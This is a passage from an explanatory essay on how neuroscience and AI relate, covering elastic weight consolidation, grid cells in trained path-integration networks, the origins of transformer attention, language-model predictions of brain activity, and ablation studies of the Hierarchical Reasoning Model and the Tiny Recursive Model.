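L_B is the ordinary error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after task A. λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ measures how important the weight is to task A. To compute it, researchers take examples from task A, find how steeply the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer changes with that weight, square the slope and average over the examples. If a weight barely affects the answers, its F is close to 0 and training on task B can change it freely.

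Suppose a weight θ was 0 after task A, and the error on task B alone is ½(θ − 4)², which is lowest at θ = 4. The combined formula is lowest at θ = 4/(1 + λF). The weight therefore moves to 3.2 if λF is 0.25, but only to 0.4 if λF is 9, in which case the network has to solve task B mostly with other weights.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. With ordinary training, it forgot the early tasks. A penalty that protected all the weights equally preserved the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the next ones. With EWC, which protects weights according to their importance to earlier tasks, the network retained the old tasks and learned the new ones. The importance weighting therefore made the difference, and it is the part of EWC that resembles consolidation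 in the brain. They then trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. With EWC it could play several of them, while with ordinary training it was good at only about one at a time. The EWC network still did worse than ten networks that had each learned one game.

Neuroscience therefore guided EWC, although the formula comes from statistics. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived it as an approximation to Bayesian updating, in which the result of learning task A becomes the starting assumption for task B.

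EWC has had less influence on major systems than replay. Researchers still study and use it. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) compares ways of calculating F, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes EWC as one method for updating a model on new data. But there is no public evidence that the companies behind the leading language models rely on it. They can often prevent forgetting by mixing old data with new. OpenAI did this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Training on human feedback alone had made the model worse at some tasks, so OpenAI also kept training it on ordinary text. This is closer than EWC to the remedy McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995.

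### What grid cells are

An animal walking in the dark can keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. In 2005 Torkel Hafting, Edvard Moser, May-Britt Moser and colleagues reported cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex that looked well suited to this. A place cell usually fires in one or a few spots, but each of these cells fired in many, arranged in a regular pattern of equilateral triangles across the whole floor. The team named them grid cells. The Mosers shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with John O'Keefe, who had discovered place cells.

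Grid cells come in a handful of groups called modules. Cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation, and differ only in how far their pattern is shifted. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

A corridor with 60 positions shows why a brain might use such a code. With one place cell per position, it would take 60 cells. Three modules whose patterns repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps, with one cell for each shift, need only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 cells, and each position still has its own combination of active cells. At position 17 the active cells are number 2 in the first module, 1 in the second and 2 in the third (the remainders when 17 is divided by 3, 4 and 5). One step forward changes these to 0, 2 and 3. Each module moves on by one, wherever the animal is. A code of 12 cells with irregular firing spots could also distinguish the positions, but the brain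 would have to learn separately what a step does in each place.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, argue that grid cells exist to provide a code that is both compact and easy to update. They cite experiments in which removing a receptor from the region disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and made mice worse at path integration.

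### Networks that grew grids

In 2018 two groups reported that networks could develop grid-like cells through training. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), trained a recurrent network to report its coordinates from only its speed and direction. Some of its units became active in a repeating pattern, though often a square one, and others responded in bands or near the borders.

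Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, came closer to the biology. Their network, built at DeepMind, received velocity signals from a simulated rat in a 2.2-metre square. They trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and of head direction cells, which signal which way an animal is facing. They justified these targets by noting that both cell types appear in rat pups before mature grid cells do. After 15 seconds of movement, the network's estimate of its position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. In the layer just before the output, 129 of the 512 units had a significant hexagonal pattern. The spacings of these patterns clustered around three values, each about 1.5 times the previous one, much as in rodents.

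Retraining from scratch 100 times gave similar proportions of grid-like units. But these units appeared only with regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop a network from relying too much on particular units or weights. The main one was dropout, which switches off a random half of the layer's units at each step.

DeepMind (2018) presented the work as a test of the theory that grid cells let animals head straight for a remembered goal. The researchers built the network into a reinforcement learning agent, which received the current activity of the grid layer and a copy of its activity from the last time the agent had reached the goal. They compared it with an agent that got place cell activity instead, and with a standard agent that had neither. These are the average scores in mazes with many rooms, where each arrival at the goal earned 10 points:

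| Maze | Grid agent | Place cell agent | Standard agent | Professional human player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed layout | 347 | 259 | 137 | 261 |
| Doors that open and close | 284 | 91 | 49 | 241 |
| Larger maze, no retraining | 367 | 176 | 219 | not tested |

The agent also took shortcuts when new doors opened, which the others rarely did. These results are impressive, but they don't show that the hexagonal pattern was responsible. The standard agent wasn't trained to track its position, so the two agents differed in several ways. A more direct test silenced a quarter of the units that carried the memory of the goal. The agent scored 126 with the most grid-like quarter silenced and 153 with a random quarter silenced. Banino and colleagues suggested that the difference was small because the agents had trained with units silenced and learned to compensate. It could also mean that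 much of the benefit came from having any good code for position.

### Eleven thousand networks

The 2018 papers suggested that evolution arrived at grid cells because any system that learns path integration will develop them. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration. They varied the architecture, the training method and, most importantly, the target, which is the form in which the network has to report its position. They used a lenient standard, counting a network as having grid cells if a single unit had a high enough grid score, and they concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before.

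Most of the networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but very few developed anything like grid cells. Grid cells did not appear in networks trained to output coordinates, or in those trained to match simulated place cells with a plain bell-shaped response. They appeared when each simulated place cell had a surround, a ring around its preferred spot where its activity drops below the baseline. The exact formula for the surround also mattered. Several earlier papers had described one kind, but the published code used another, and Schaeffer and colleagues got no grids when they trained networks on the version in the papers.

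Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) worked out the mathematical reason in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. A layer that has to reproduce the place cells with limited capacity will rely mainly on the spatial waves that are strongest in them. For a plain bell-shaped bump, the strongest wave is flat, with no repeats. With a surround, it has a particular wavelength. In one dimension, take a bump with a width (standard deviation) of 12 cm and subtract one that is twice as wide and half as tall. The strongest wave then repeats about every 78 cm, and if both widths double, so does the wavelength. In two dimensions, waves of that length can run in any direction. If the units' activity cannot go below zero, as firing rates cannot, the best combination is three waves at 60° to one another, which add up to a hexagonal grid.

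So whoever chooses the target also chooses the spacing of the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this by varying the width, and found that each network had only one module, whereas a rat has several. When they gave the simulated place cells a mix of sizes and several firing spots each, as real ones have, the networks tracked position as well as before but the grids disappeared.

Sorscher and colleagues agree with part of this criticism. They found that the units in Banino's network scored no higher for hexagonal pattern than smoothed random noise. They also showed that the same grids appear in a network that receives place cell activity and does no path integration. They claimed that grids arise in networks that path integrate under "simple biologically plausible constraints", which include the surround. Their networks had some advantages over Banino's, such as tracking position beyond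 the walls of the training area.

Sorscher and others replied to the 2022 paper within months. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, they treated the criticism as a complaint about hidden fine-tuning, argued that the existing theory already explained the new results, and said that plain bell-shaped targets could produce grids with suitable settings. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the code released in support used a different architecture with heavy dropout. When they reduced the dropout, the grid pattern disappeared but the tracking stayed good. Sorscher and others also reported that grids were robust to the width of the target, but only over a range of 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues found them fragile between 8 and 20 cm.

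Dorrell and Whittington consider the fine-tuning a minor issue, since evolution could have selected whichever values work. They take the surround more seriously, because nobody has observed it in real place cells. That seems right, because a model can need precise settings and still be correct, but it has a serious problem if its key ingredient is missing from the animal.

### Being given the answer

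A model predicts a finding if it would have led researchers there without their knowing the finding in advance. Knowledge of grid cells could have shaped these networks in two ways, through the training target, whose surround nearly determined the grid pattern, and through selection. Researchers who try many settings and publish the ones that produce grids have used grid cells to choose the model, even if grid cells appear nowhere in the code. Schaeffer and colleagues think it "highly improbable" that the networks would have suggested grid cells to anyone who had not heard of them.

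Older theory did better. In 1997 Alexei Samsonovich and McNaughton proposed that a limited number of neurons could do path integration over a large space if their code repeated. This implied that some cells would fire in a regular lattice of spots, eight years before anyone reported such cells, although Samsonovich and McNaughton expected the lattice to be square. Later models of this kind had the hexagonal pattern built in by hand, so they did not predict it. But they also implied that two grid cells should keep the same relation to each other in every environment and during sleep, which experimenters later confirmed.

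High neural predictivity doesn't settle the question for these networks, just as it didn't for the vision networks. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks of this type explained activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks scored higher when their activity varied along more independent dimensions, which gives a linear fit more independent signals to combine. As a control on rat recordings, Sorscher and colleagues generated random maps with the same average and spatial correlations as real cells, and these predicted a rat's cells about as well as another rat's cells did.

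### What path integration explains

In 2023 Schaeffer, Khona and others produced several grid modules without place cell targets by training networks to keep their codes for different places well apart, use little capacity and update consistently as they move. This result is less open to the objection that the researchers built in the answer, because none of those goals includes a repeating pattern, but the people who chose the goals knew a great deal about grid cells. The training procedure also matters. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) found hexagonal patterns only when training proceeded in small, tightly limited steps, and square ones otherwise.

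Dorrell and Whittington conclude that path integration is necessary but not sufficient to explain grid cells. If a network only has to encode position efficiently, the best solution is usually place cells, which fire in one or several locations. Some versions of the problem produce hexagonal cells, but their orientations differ, whereas real cells in a module share an orientation. Adding path integration aligns them. Producing several modules also requires an objective that rewards separating positions the code still confuses and gives no credit for moving other positions further apart.

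The remaining mismatch is in how the networks update their position. In rats, some grid cells also respond to the direction of movement, and their connections appear to push the activity along to the next cells, as hand-built models had proposed. No trained network has yet reproduced this. In some standard recurrent networks, the units that respond in bands do the path integration, and the network can track its position without its grid cells. But Sorscher and colleagues had found that removing the most grid-like units from their own network badly damaged its tracking, so the role of grid cells is unsettled even in artificial networks.

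## Transformers and the brain's language areas

Google researchers designed the transformer in 2017 to translate between languages. The papers that introduced its central operation, attention, present it as a solution to practical problems in translation rather than an idea from brain research, although it shares its name with a mental ability. AI's influence on neuroscience is easier to document, because neuroscientists now use language models to predict activity in human brains, though they disagree about what accurate predictions show.

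### Attention in three words

A transformer represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. (Real models often split words into smaller pieces.) Attention updates each word's vector with information from other words. The network first multiplies the vector by three tables of learned weights, which gives three new vectors, the word's query, key and value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would help to interpret the word, the key encodes what kind of information the word can supply, and the value is that information. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, combined them as

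output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each key.

Take the sentence "the dog barked", and suppose the query for "barked" is (2, 0, 0, 1). With invented keys and values, the calculation for that word looks like this:

| Word | Key | Score | Score / √4 | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
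| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| dog | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| barked | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |

The score measures how well the query and key match. For "dog" it is 2×2 + 0×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 4. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, since very large scores would make the gradients used in backpropagation almost zero. The softmax then raises e to the power of each scaled score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total so that the weights add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values, 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10) = (6.7, 2.4). The new vector for "barked" carries mostly information from "dog".

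This calculation doesn't depend on word order, so a transformer also adds a code for each word's position to its vector. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention operations, or heads, in parallel so that different heads could pick up different relations between words. With one head and about the same amount of computation, their model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 25.8 to 24.9.

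### The origin of attention

Researchers added attention to machine translation three years before the transformer, to fix a weakness in existing systems. The neural translation systems of 2014 used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector and another to write the translation from it. Quality dropped sharply on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the single vector was the bottleneck. Their system kept a vector for every source word and, before producing each new word, scored all of these vectors and took a weighted average.

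The BLEU score rose from 17.8 to 26.8 in networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, and the new system's performance did not decline on long sentences. An older system that translated phrase by phrase scored higher, at 33.3. But after longer training, the new system slightly beat it, 36.2 to 35.6, on sentences containing only words in the new system's vocabulary.

Bahdanau and colleagues called their system RNNsearch and described what it did as a soft search. They used the word "attention" only in a short passage after the equations, to explain them intuitively. The closest precedent they discussed was a program by Alex Graves that generated handwriting, and they cited no research on the brain.

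Bahdanau later gave a fuller account in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024. His first plan used two cursors, one moving through the source and the other through the translation, but it proved too complicated. He then thought of letting the network learn where to look in the source. He said this idea came partly from the translation exercises he did when learning English at school, in which the eyes move back and forth between the two texts. Yoshua Bengio added the name "attention" in one of the last rounds of editing.

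The transformer's designers wanted to make better use of chips that can do many calculations at once. A recurrent network can't use them fully because it has to process a sentence one word after another. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention mechanism, so information could pass between any two words in one step, however far apart they were. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the previous best. None of the 40 works they cited is about neuroscience.

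The 2026 workshop report by Zador and colleagues nevertheless traces transformer attention to a "cortical principle" of selective processing. The original papers don't support this claim, and it describes the mechanism poorly. A transformer compares every word with every other, relevant or not, and only then gives most of them small weights, so a text of 1,000 words needs about a million comparisons per head. Bahdanau and colleagues mentioned having to score every source word as a drawback of their method. The weights do compete, since they have to add up to 1, but this doesn't reduce the computation.

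In 2014 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind built a network closer to the principle. They modeled it on human vision, so it processed an image through a series of small glimpses rather than in full. Bahdanau and colleagues did not cite this work, and transformers do not process their input in glimpses.

The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* also distinguishes two meanings of "attention". Cognitive neuroscientists use the word for the way expectations or deliberate control change how the brain processes information, whereas transformer attention measures how strongly pairs of words are related. The essay adds that transformer attention multiplies two sets of activity together, which is awkward for neurons because they normally combine activity with synaptic strengths.

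The field borrowed the word "attention" but not the brain's mechanism, and brain research did not guide the design. Hassabis and colleagues argued in 2017 that AI often takes ideas from neuroscience without saying so, and Bahdanau's email does reveal an influence that the 2014 paper left out. But that influence was his memory of doing schoolwork, which did not depend on findings about brains.

### A link to the hippocampus

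Neuroscientists then found that the transformer resembled the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that James Whittington, Timothy Behrens and others had published in 2020. Whittington, Warren and Behrens described the resemblance in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021), where they wrote that the transformer "was developed without the brain in mind".

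That model keeps track of its location by path integration and stores memories that bind each location to what was there. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the stored memories, each a vector that combines a place and an observation, a Hebbian rule adds them all into one table of connection strengths, M = Σ pᵀp. To recall something, the model multiplies a cue q by this table:

qM = Σ (q · p) p

Each memory is weighted in the sum by how well it matches the cue. This is attention without the softmax, with the memories serving as both keys and values. Whittington and colleagues had to simplify the older model slightly, taking only one step of its recall process and leaving out a nonlinearity. The basic idea goes back to a memory network that John Hopfield described in 1982. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a modern version of that network performs the same operation as attention.

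Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer to match. Its queries and keys came only from position codes, its values came only from observations, and it could attend only to the past. Most importantly, it computed each position code from the previous one and the action just taken, instead of using a fixed list of codes as a standard transformer does. They trained it to predict its next observation as it moved around simulated spaces. If it observed a cat, then went north, east, south and west, it should predict the cat again, even if it had never moved west from that spot before.

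The learned position codes resembled grid cells and band cells (neurons that fire in parallel stripes across an environment). Units that computed the softmax were active in particular places, like place cells, and became active in unrelated places in a new environment. The transformer also learned much faster than the 2020 model, but Whittington and colleagues had not optimised the older model's code and did not claim the comparison was fair.

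Their work also partly answers The Transmitter's objection about multiplication. In a circuit that Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield had proposed, the keys and values of past events are synaptic strengths, and only the query is current activity. The circuit needs one memory neuron for every stored memory. A mismatch remains because the new locations of real place cells are not entirely random and tend to fit the firing of particular grid cells. Whittington and colleagues suggested that a second group of hippocampal cells could account for this.

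This explanation came after the fact, but it is better grounded than many because it rests on equations as well as similar-looking activity. However, it covers only a modified transformer doing a navigation task. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the comparison to transformers in general because both systems bind separate items into relations and retrieve context from partial cues. It presents the analogy as functional rather than anatomical. Many associative memories would fit that description. The analogy also fits poorly with the ability transformers are best known for, language, because people with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand it. Whittington and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested that cortical areas might run a similar computation with short-term memory.

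### Predicting the language areas

Language depends mainly on a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. To compare language models with this network, researchers give a person and a model the same text and use a linear fit to predict the person's brain recordings from the model's activity, as vision researchers did with convolutional networks.

Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2021. They tested 43 models on three existing datasets:

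- fMRI from 10 people reading short passages
- recordings from 97 electrodes on the brains of 5 people reading 52 sentences
- fMRI from 5 people listening to 8 stories

GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, predicted the recordings best. On the passages, it accounted for 100% of the explainable variance. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, from how well other people's recordings predicted each participant's. For the passages, the ceiling was a correlation of about 0.32, so the model explained roughly a tenth of the total variation in the signal.

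Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Even untrained transformers, with random weights, matched the brain surprisingly well. The team suggested that the architecture itself might make a network more brain-like.

In 2022, Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King compared many language models with fMRI and magnetoencephalography recordings from about 100 people, who each read 400 isolated sentences. They found that how closely a model matched the recordings depended mainly on how well it predicted words from their context, and concluded that models and brains "partially converge".

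Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and colleagues recorded from electrodes in nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. GPT-2's vector for a word helped predict brain activity recorded before the speaker said that word, which suggested that listeners were anticipating it. In 2025 Ines Schönmann and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. Neighbouring words in natural speech are related, so a word's vector also carries information about the words before it. When they replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which involves no anticipation by a listener, they found the same early "prediction".

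### Shuffled sentences

The most detailed criticism concerns the 2021 study, in which Schrimpf and colleagues randomly assigned individual sentences to the training and test data. But fMRI signals drift slowly, so scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If three sentences of a passage are in the training data and the fourth is in the test data, a model can predict the scan for the fourth just by representing that sentence similarly to its neighbours.

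Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, showed how much the split between training and test data matters, using a baseline that has no information about language. It gives each passage its own code and neighbouring sentences similar codes. When sentences were shuffled between the training and test sets, the baseline predicted the fMRI data better than GPT2-XL, and it accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of the two passage experiments and 63% in the other. When whole passages are held out for testing, such a baseline cannot predict anything. Holding out whole passages also changed which layers of GPT2-XL matched the brain best, from the early and late layers to the middle ones.

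Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole passages for testing and asked which simple features could predict brain activity as well as GPT2-XL. The table gives the share of variance explained. The first four rows add one feature at a time, and each shows the best-scoring combination that includes the new feature.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 1.34% | 3.14% |
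| + word vectors that ignore context | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| + word senses and syntax | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| + GPT2-XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |

In the second experiment, length, position and context-free word vectors beat GPT2-XL. When Feghhi and colleagues chose the best combination separately for each voxel, these features accounted for 81% and 90% of what GPT2-XL explained. So most of GPT2-XL's success on these data does not require processing words in context, although a small part does.

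The untrained model's score has an even simpler explanation, since sentence length and position accounted for 98% of it in one experiment and all of it in the other. The model's first layer turns random inputs into outputs that are positive on average, so their sum over a sentence grows with the number of words. Its position codes, though random, are the same for every passage. The score is therefore not evidence that the transformer's architecture is inherently brain-like.

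In a larger analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) retested Schrimpf and colleagues' finding that models like GPT-2, which read from left to right, predict brain data better than models that see the words on both sides. That finding had seemed to fit the idea that the brain predicts the next word. When the test data came from separate passages, sentences or stories, the left-to-right models, including newer ones such as Llama 3.2, had no consistent advantage over those models or over recurrent networks. However, GPT2-XL still predicted all three datasets better than the baseline without language, including the story data, where the 2024 analysis had found only chance performance. Models that take context into account also consistently beat context-free word vectors when each was used alone.

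### What the criticism leaves standing

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who has worked with Hasson, reviewed a preprint of the larger analysis in *Open reviews* (2025). He called it "unequivocally correct" about shuffling but warned against extending its criticism to the whole field. Most of the studies he checked, including those by Caucheteux and King and by Goldstein's group, had held out continuous stretches of data. The three datasets are also small and, in his view, odd, with isolated sentences or short passages that may not show what a language model can do. Hadidi and colleagues agree that many studies avoid these errors. The 2024 paper had noted that the gap between simple features and language models might be much larger in datasets with many hours of recordings per person.

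Later work supports the basic finding that language models predict brain activity. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that the models significantly predict activity across a wide network of brain areas in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations remain when researchers compress the models' activity to fewer dimensions, and that they appear only with models trained on human language.

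It is much less certain that the match means brains and models share a computation. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argued that models fit the brain because they learn many useful features of language, and that next-word prediction happens to be a good way to learn them. Within a single model, the layers that best predict the next word differ from those that best match the brain. The study of three languages also supports their argument, since how improbable each word was according to the model did not reproduce the pattern of scores across layers.

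*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* used a language model to propose explanations for brain responses that GPT-2 XL predicted badly. The two main themes were social and emotional understanding, and common sense about the physical world. Training GPT-2 XL further on texts about these themes improved its predictions, but the brain data came only from people reading or hearing stories.

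### Do larger models predict better?

GPT2-XL is tiny by current standards, and larger models predict brain responses better. In 2023, Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Huth tested models with 125 million to 30 billion weights on fMRI from three people who had listened to many hours of stories. The models' prediction scores rose steadily with the logarithm of their size, by about 15% over the whole range. In some areas, including the higher auditory cortex, the predictions came close to the noise ceiling.

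Larger models also have longer vectors, which give the linear fit more features to use. In a 2024 study of epilepsy patients, Zhuoqiao Hong and colleagues compressed every model's activity to the same number of dimensions, and larger models still predicted brain activity better. But in a 2025 study that followed models of eight sizes through training, Badr AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and colleagues found that size no longer reliably predicted the match to the language network once they controlled for the number of features. The link between next-word prediction and brain match also faded once models surpassed human proficiency, much as the link between accuracy and brain match had faded for the most accurate vision networks. The two groups used different recordings and different brain areas, so both could be right about their own data.

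The broadest recent test, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, covers 630 language and vision models with up to 72 billion weights. Among the language models, performance had a correlation of 0.89 with how closely a model matched brain activity. But the fMRI data came from people looking at photographs, so the result concerns how the brain represents the meaning of scenes and doesn't settle the disagreement about the language areas.

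## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and what its ablations showed

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small neural network for solving puzzles that the company said it had based on the human brain. Posts about it on X drew more than 4 million views. The company published the code, so other researchers could remove or replace parts of the model and measure the effect. Within two months these researchers had evidence that the part modelled on the brain contributed little to HRM's scores.

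### A slow planner and a fast worker

In the cortex, activity in areas close to the senses changes quickly, while higher areas combine information over longer periods. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) called the brain a "compelling blueprint" and proposed that its slow areas guide the fast ones. They cited slow and fast brain waves as evidence of separate timescales, but noted in a footnote that their model's modules do not correspond to particular rhythms.

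HRM has 27 million weights and two modules, each a four-layer transformer that keeps its own state. The fast module updates its state z_L and the slow module updates z_H:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

where x is the puzzle. The fast module runs twice, then the slow module runs once, and the whole cycle repeats. The network then reads its answer from the slow state. An outer loop can feed both states back in for another pass, up to 16 times, so the model can revise its answer. During training, the program corrects the weights after every pass.

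The training method was also meant to be brain-like. The usual way to train a network that reuses its own output is to store every intermediate state and send the error back through all of them. Wang and colleagues thought a brain could not do this, so they sent the error back through only the last update of each module.

HRM was tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of an input grid and its matching output, and the solver has two attempts to apply the same rule to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3% of the public evaluation puzzles (usually quoted as 41%), compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger model.

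Wang and colleagues also compared the trained model with recordings from mouse cortex. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a system's activity varies in:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance in one direction. Equal variance in three directions gives 3²/3 = 3, and variance in only one gives 1. In the mouse, the ratio is about 2.25 times as high in higher areas as in sensory areas. In HRM it was 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one, about three times as high. Before training, both states had a ratio of about 41. So the difference came from learning, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence was only correlational. Nothing in their account implies a particular number either, so the closeness of 3 to 2.25 means little.

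### ARC Prize's tests

Wang and colleagues had compared HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1. But HRM differed from the transformer in both its two-module design and its outer loop, so the comparison could not show which had helped.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, separated the two in August 2025. It first ran HRM on hidden tasks. HRM solved 32% of those in ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* calls impressive for such a small model, and 2% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. The fall from 41% to 32% on ARC-AGI-1 was larger than usual, but much smaller than ARC Prize would expect from a model that had overfitted to the public puzzles.

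The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. The untuned replacement scored within about 5 points of HRM. HRM also does more computation per pass, which may explain part of the gap.

The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing one refinement raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the single-pass score. Most of this benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

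Wang and colleagues justified the loop with neuroscience too, listing feedback connections in the cortex among their sources. They also linked the stopping rule to the psychological distinction between fast and slow thinking. But the Universal Transformer, which they cited, had already combined a transformer that reuses its layers with a learned stopping rule. The loop that accounts for most of HRM's score was therefore available from machine learning.

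ARC Prize also found that HRM carries over little from one puzzle to another. When it answers, it sees only the input grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, not the puzzle's examples, so it must already have learned which rule goes with that code. It therefore has to train on the examples of every puzzle it will face, though never on the test answers. The original training set also included 560 other tasks, but HRM still scored 31% when trained only on the examples from the 400 evaluation tasks. Training on each puzzle's examples is a legitimate way to solve ARC puzzles, but it is much narrower than what most people mean by "reasoning".

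In October 2025 three brain researchers at MIT reached a similar conclusion about the modules. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The resulting model was about as accurate as HRM and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also questioned the claim that HRM's training is brain-like. HRM avoids sending errors back through time, but it still sends them back through the layers of each module, which is the step that critics of backpropagation have found implausible since the 1980s.

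### The Tiny Recursive Model

The same month, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montréal, published a simpler model that did much better. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) criticized HRM's developers for relying on biological arguments and publishing no ablation table, which made it hard to tell which parts helped. It explained the two states without biology, describing the slow state as the model's current answer and the fast state as its working notes. A model needs both because without the notes it has no record of how it reached the answer, and without a separate answer it has to store the answer among the notes.

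The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network for both jobs. It updates the notes six times, then the answer once, and repeats. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles with only 1,000 for training, it solved 87.4% with about 5 million weights, while HRM solved 55.0%. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one feature at a time:

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved |
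| --- | --- |
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with HRM's shortened training method | 56.5% |
| TRM with separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |

The third row is the most damaging to the claim of brain inspiration. TRM sends errors back through a full cycle of seven updates, and it loses nearly all of its advantage over HRM if it uses HRM's supposedly more brain-like shortcut. Wang and colleagues had justified the shortcut with a theorem about systems that have settled into a fixed point, a state that further updates do not change. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that HRM is unlikely to have settled after so few updates. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM violates the theorem's fixed-point assumption. They added that HRM has several fixed points, some of them wrong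 answers, and tends to stay at the first one it reaches.

TRM also scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, against 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM, and won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC Prize competition. *Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) isolated the benefit of repetition. For the same amount of computation, an ordinary transformer scored 23.75% on ARC-AGI-1 with one attempt per puzzle, and a smaller transformer that reused its layers scored 40%. With two further changes, neither taken from the brain, their model scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

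### Do two speeds help after all?

The table also contains the best evidence for HRM's design. TRM scored 15.5 points lower when it was given a single state. TRM had dropped HRM's biological argument but kept a fast state and a slow one, and the fast state updated six times per answer, up from two in HRM. A defender of HRM could say that Jolicoeur-Martineau had kept the brain-inspired part of the design.

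But TRM with a single state still solved 71.9% of the puzzles, far more than HRM, so most of the difference between the two models doesn't come from the number of states. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) also found in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that a transformer that repeatedly updated one state did about as well as HRM on Sudoku, solving 51.4% of the puzzles. A transformer that ran only once solved almost none.

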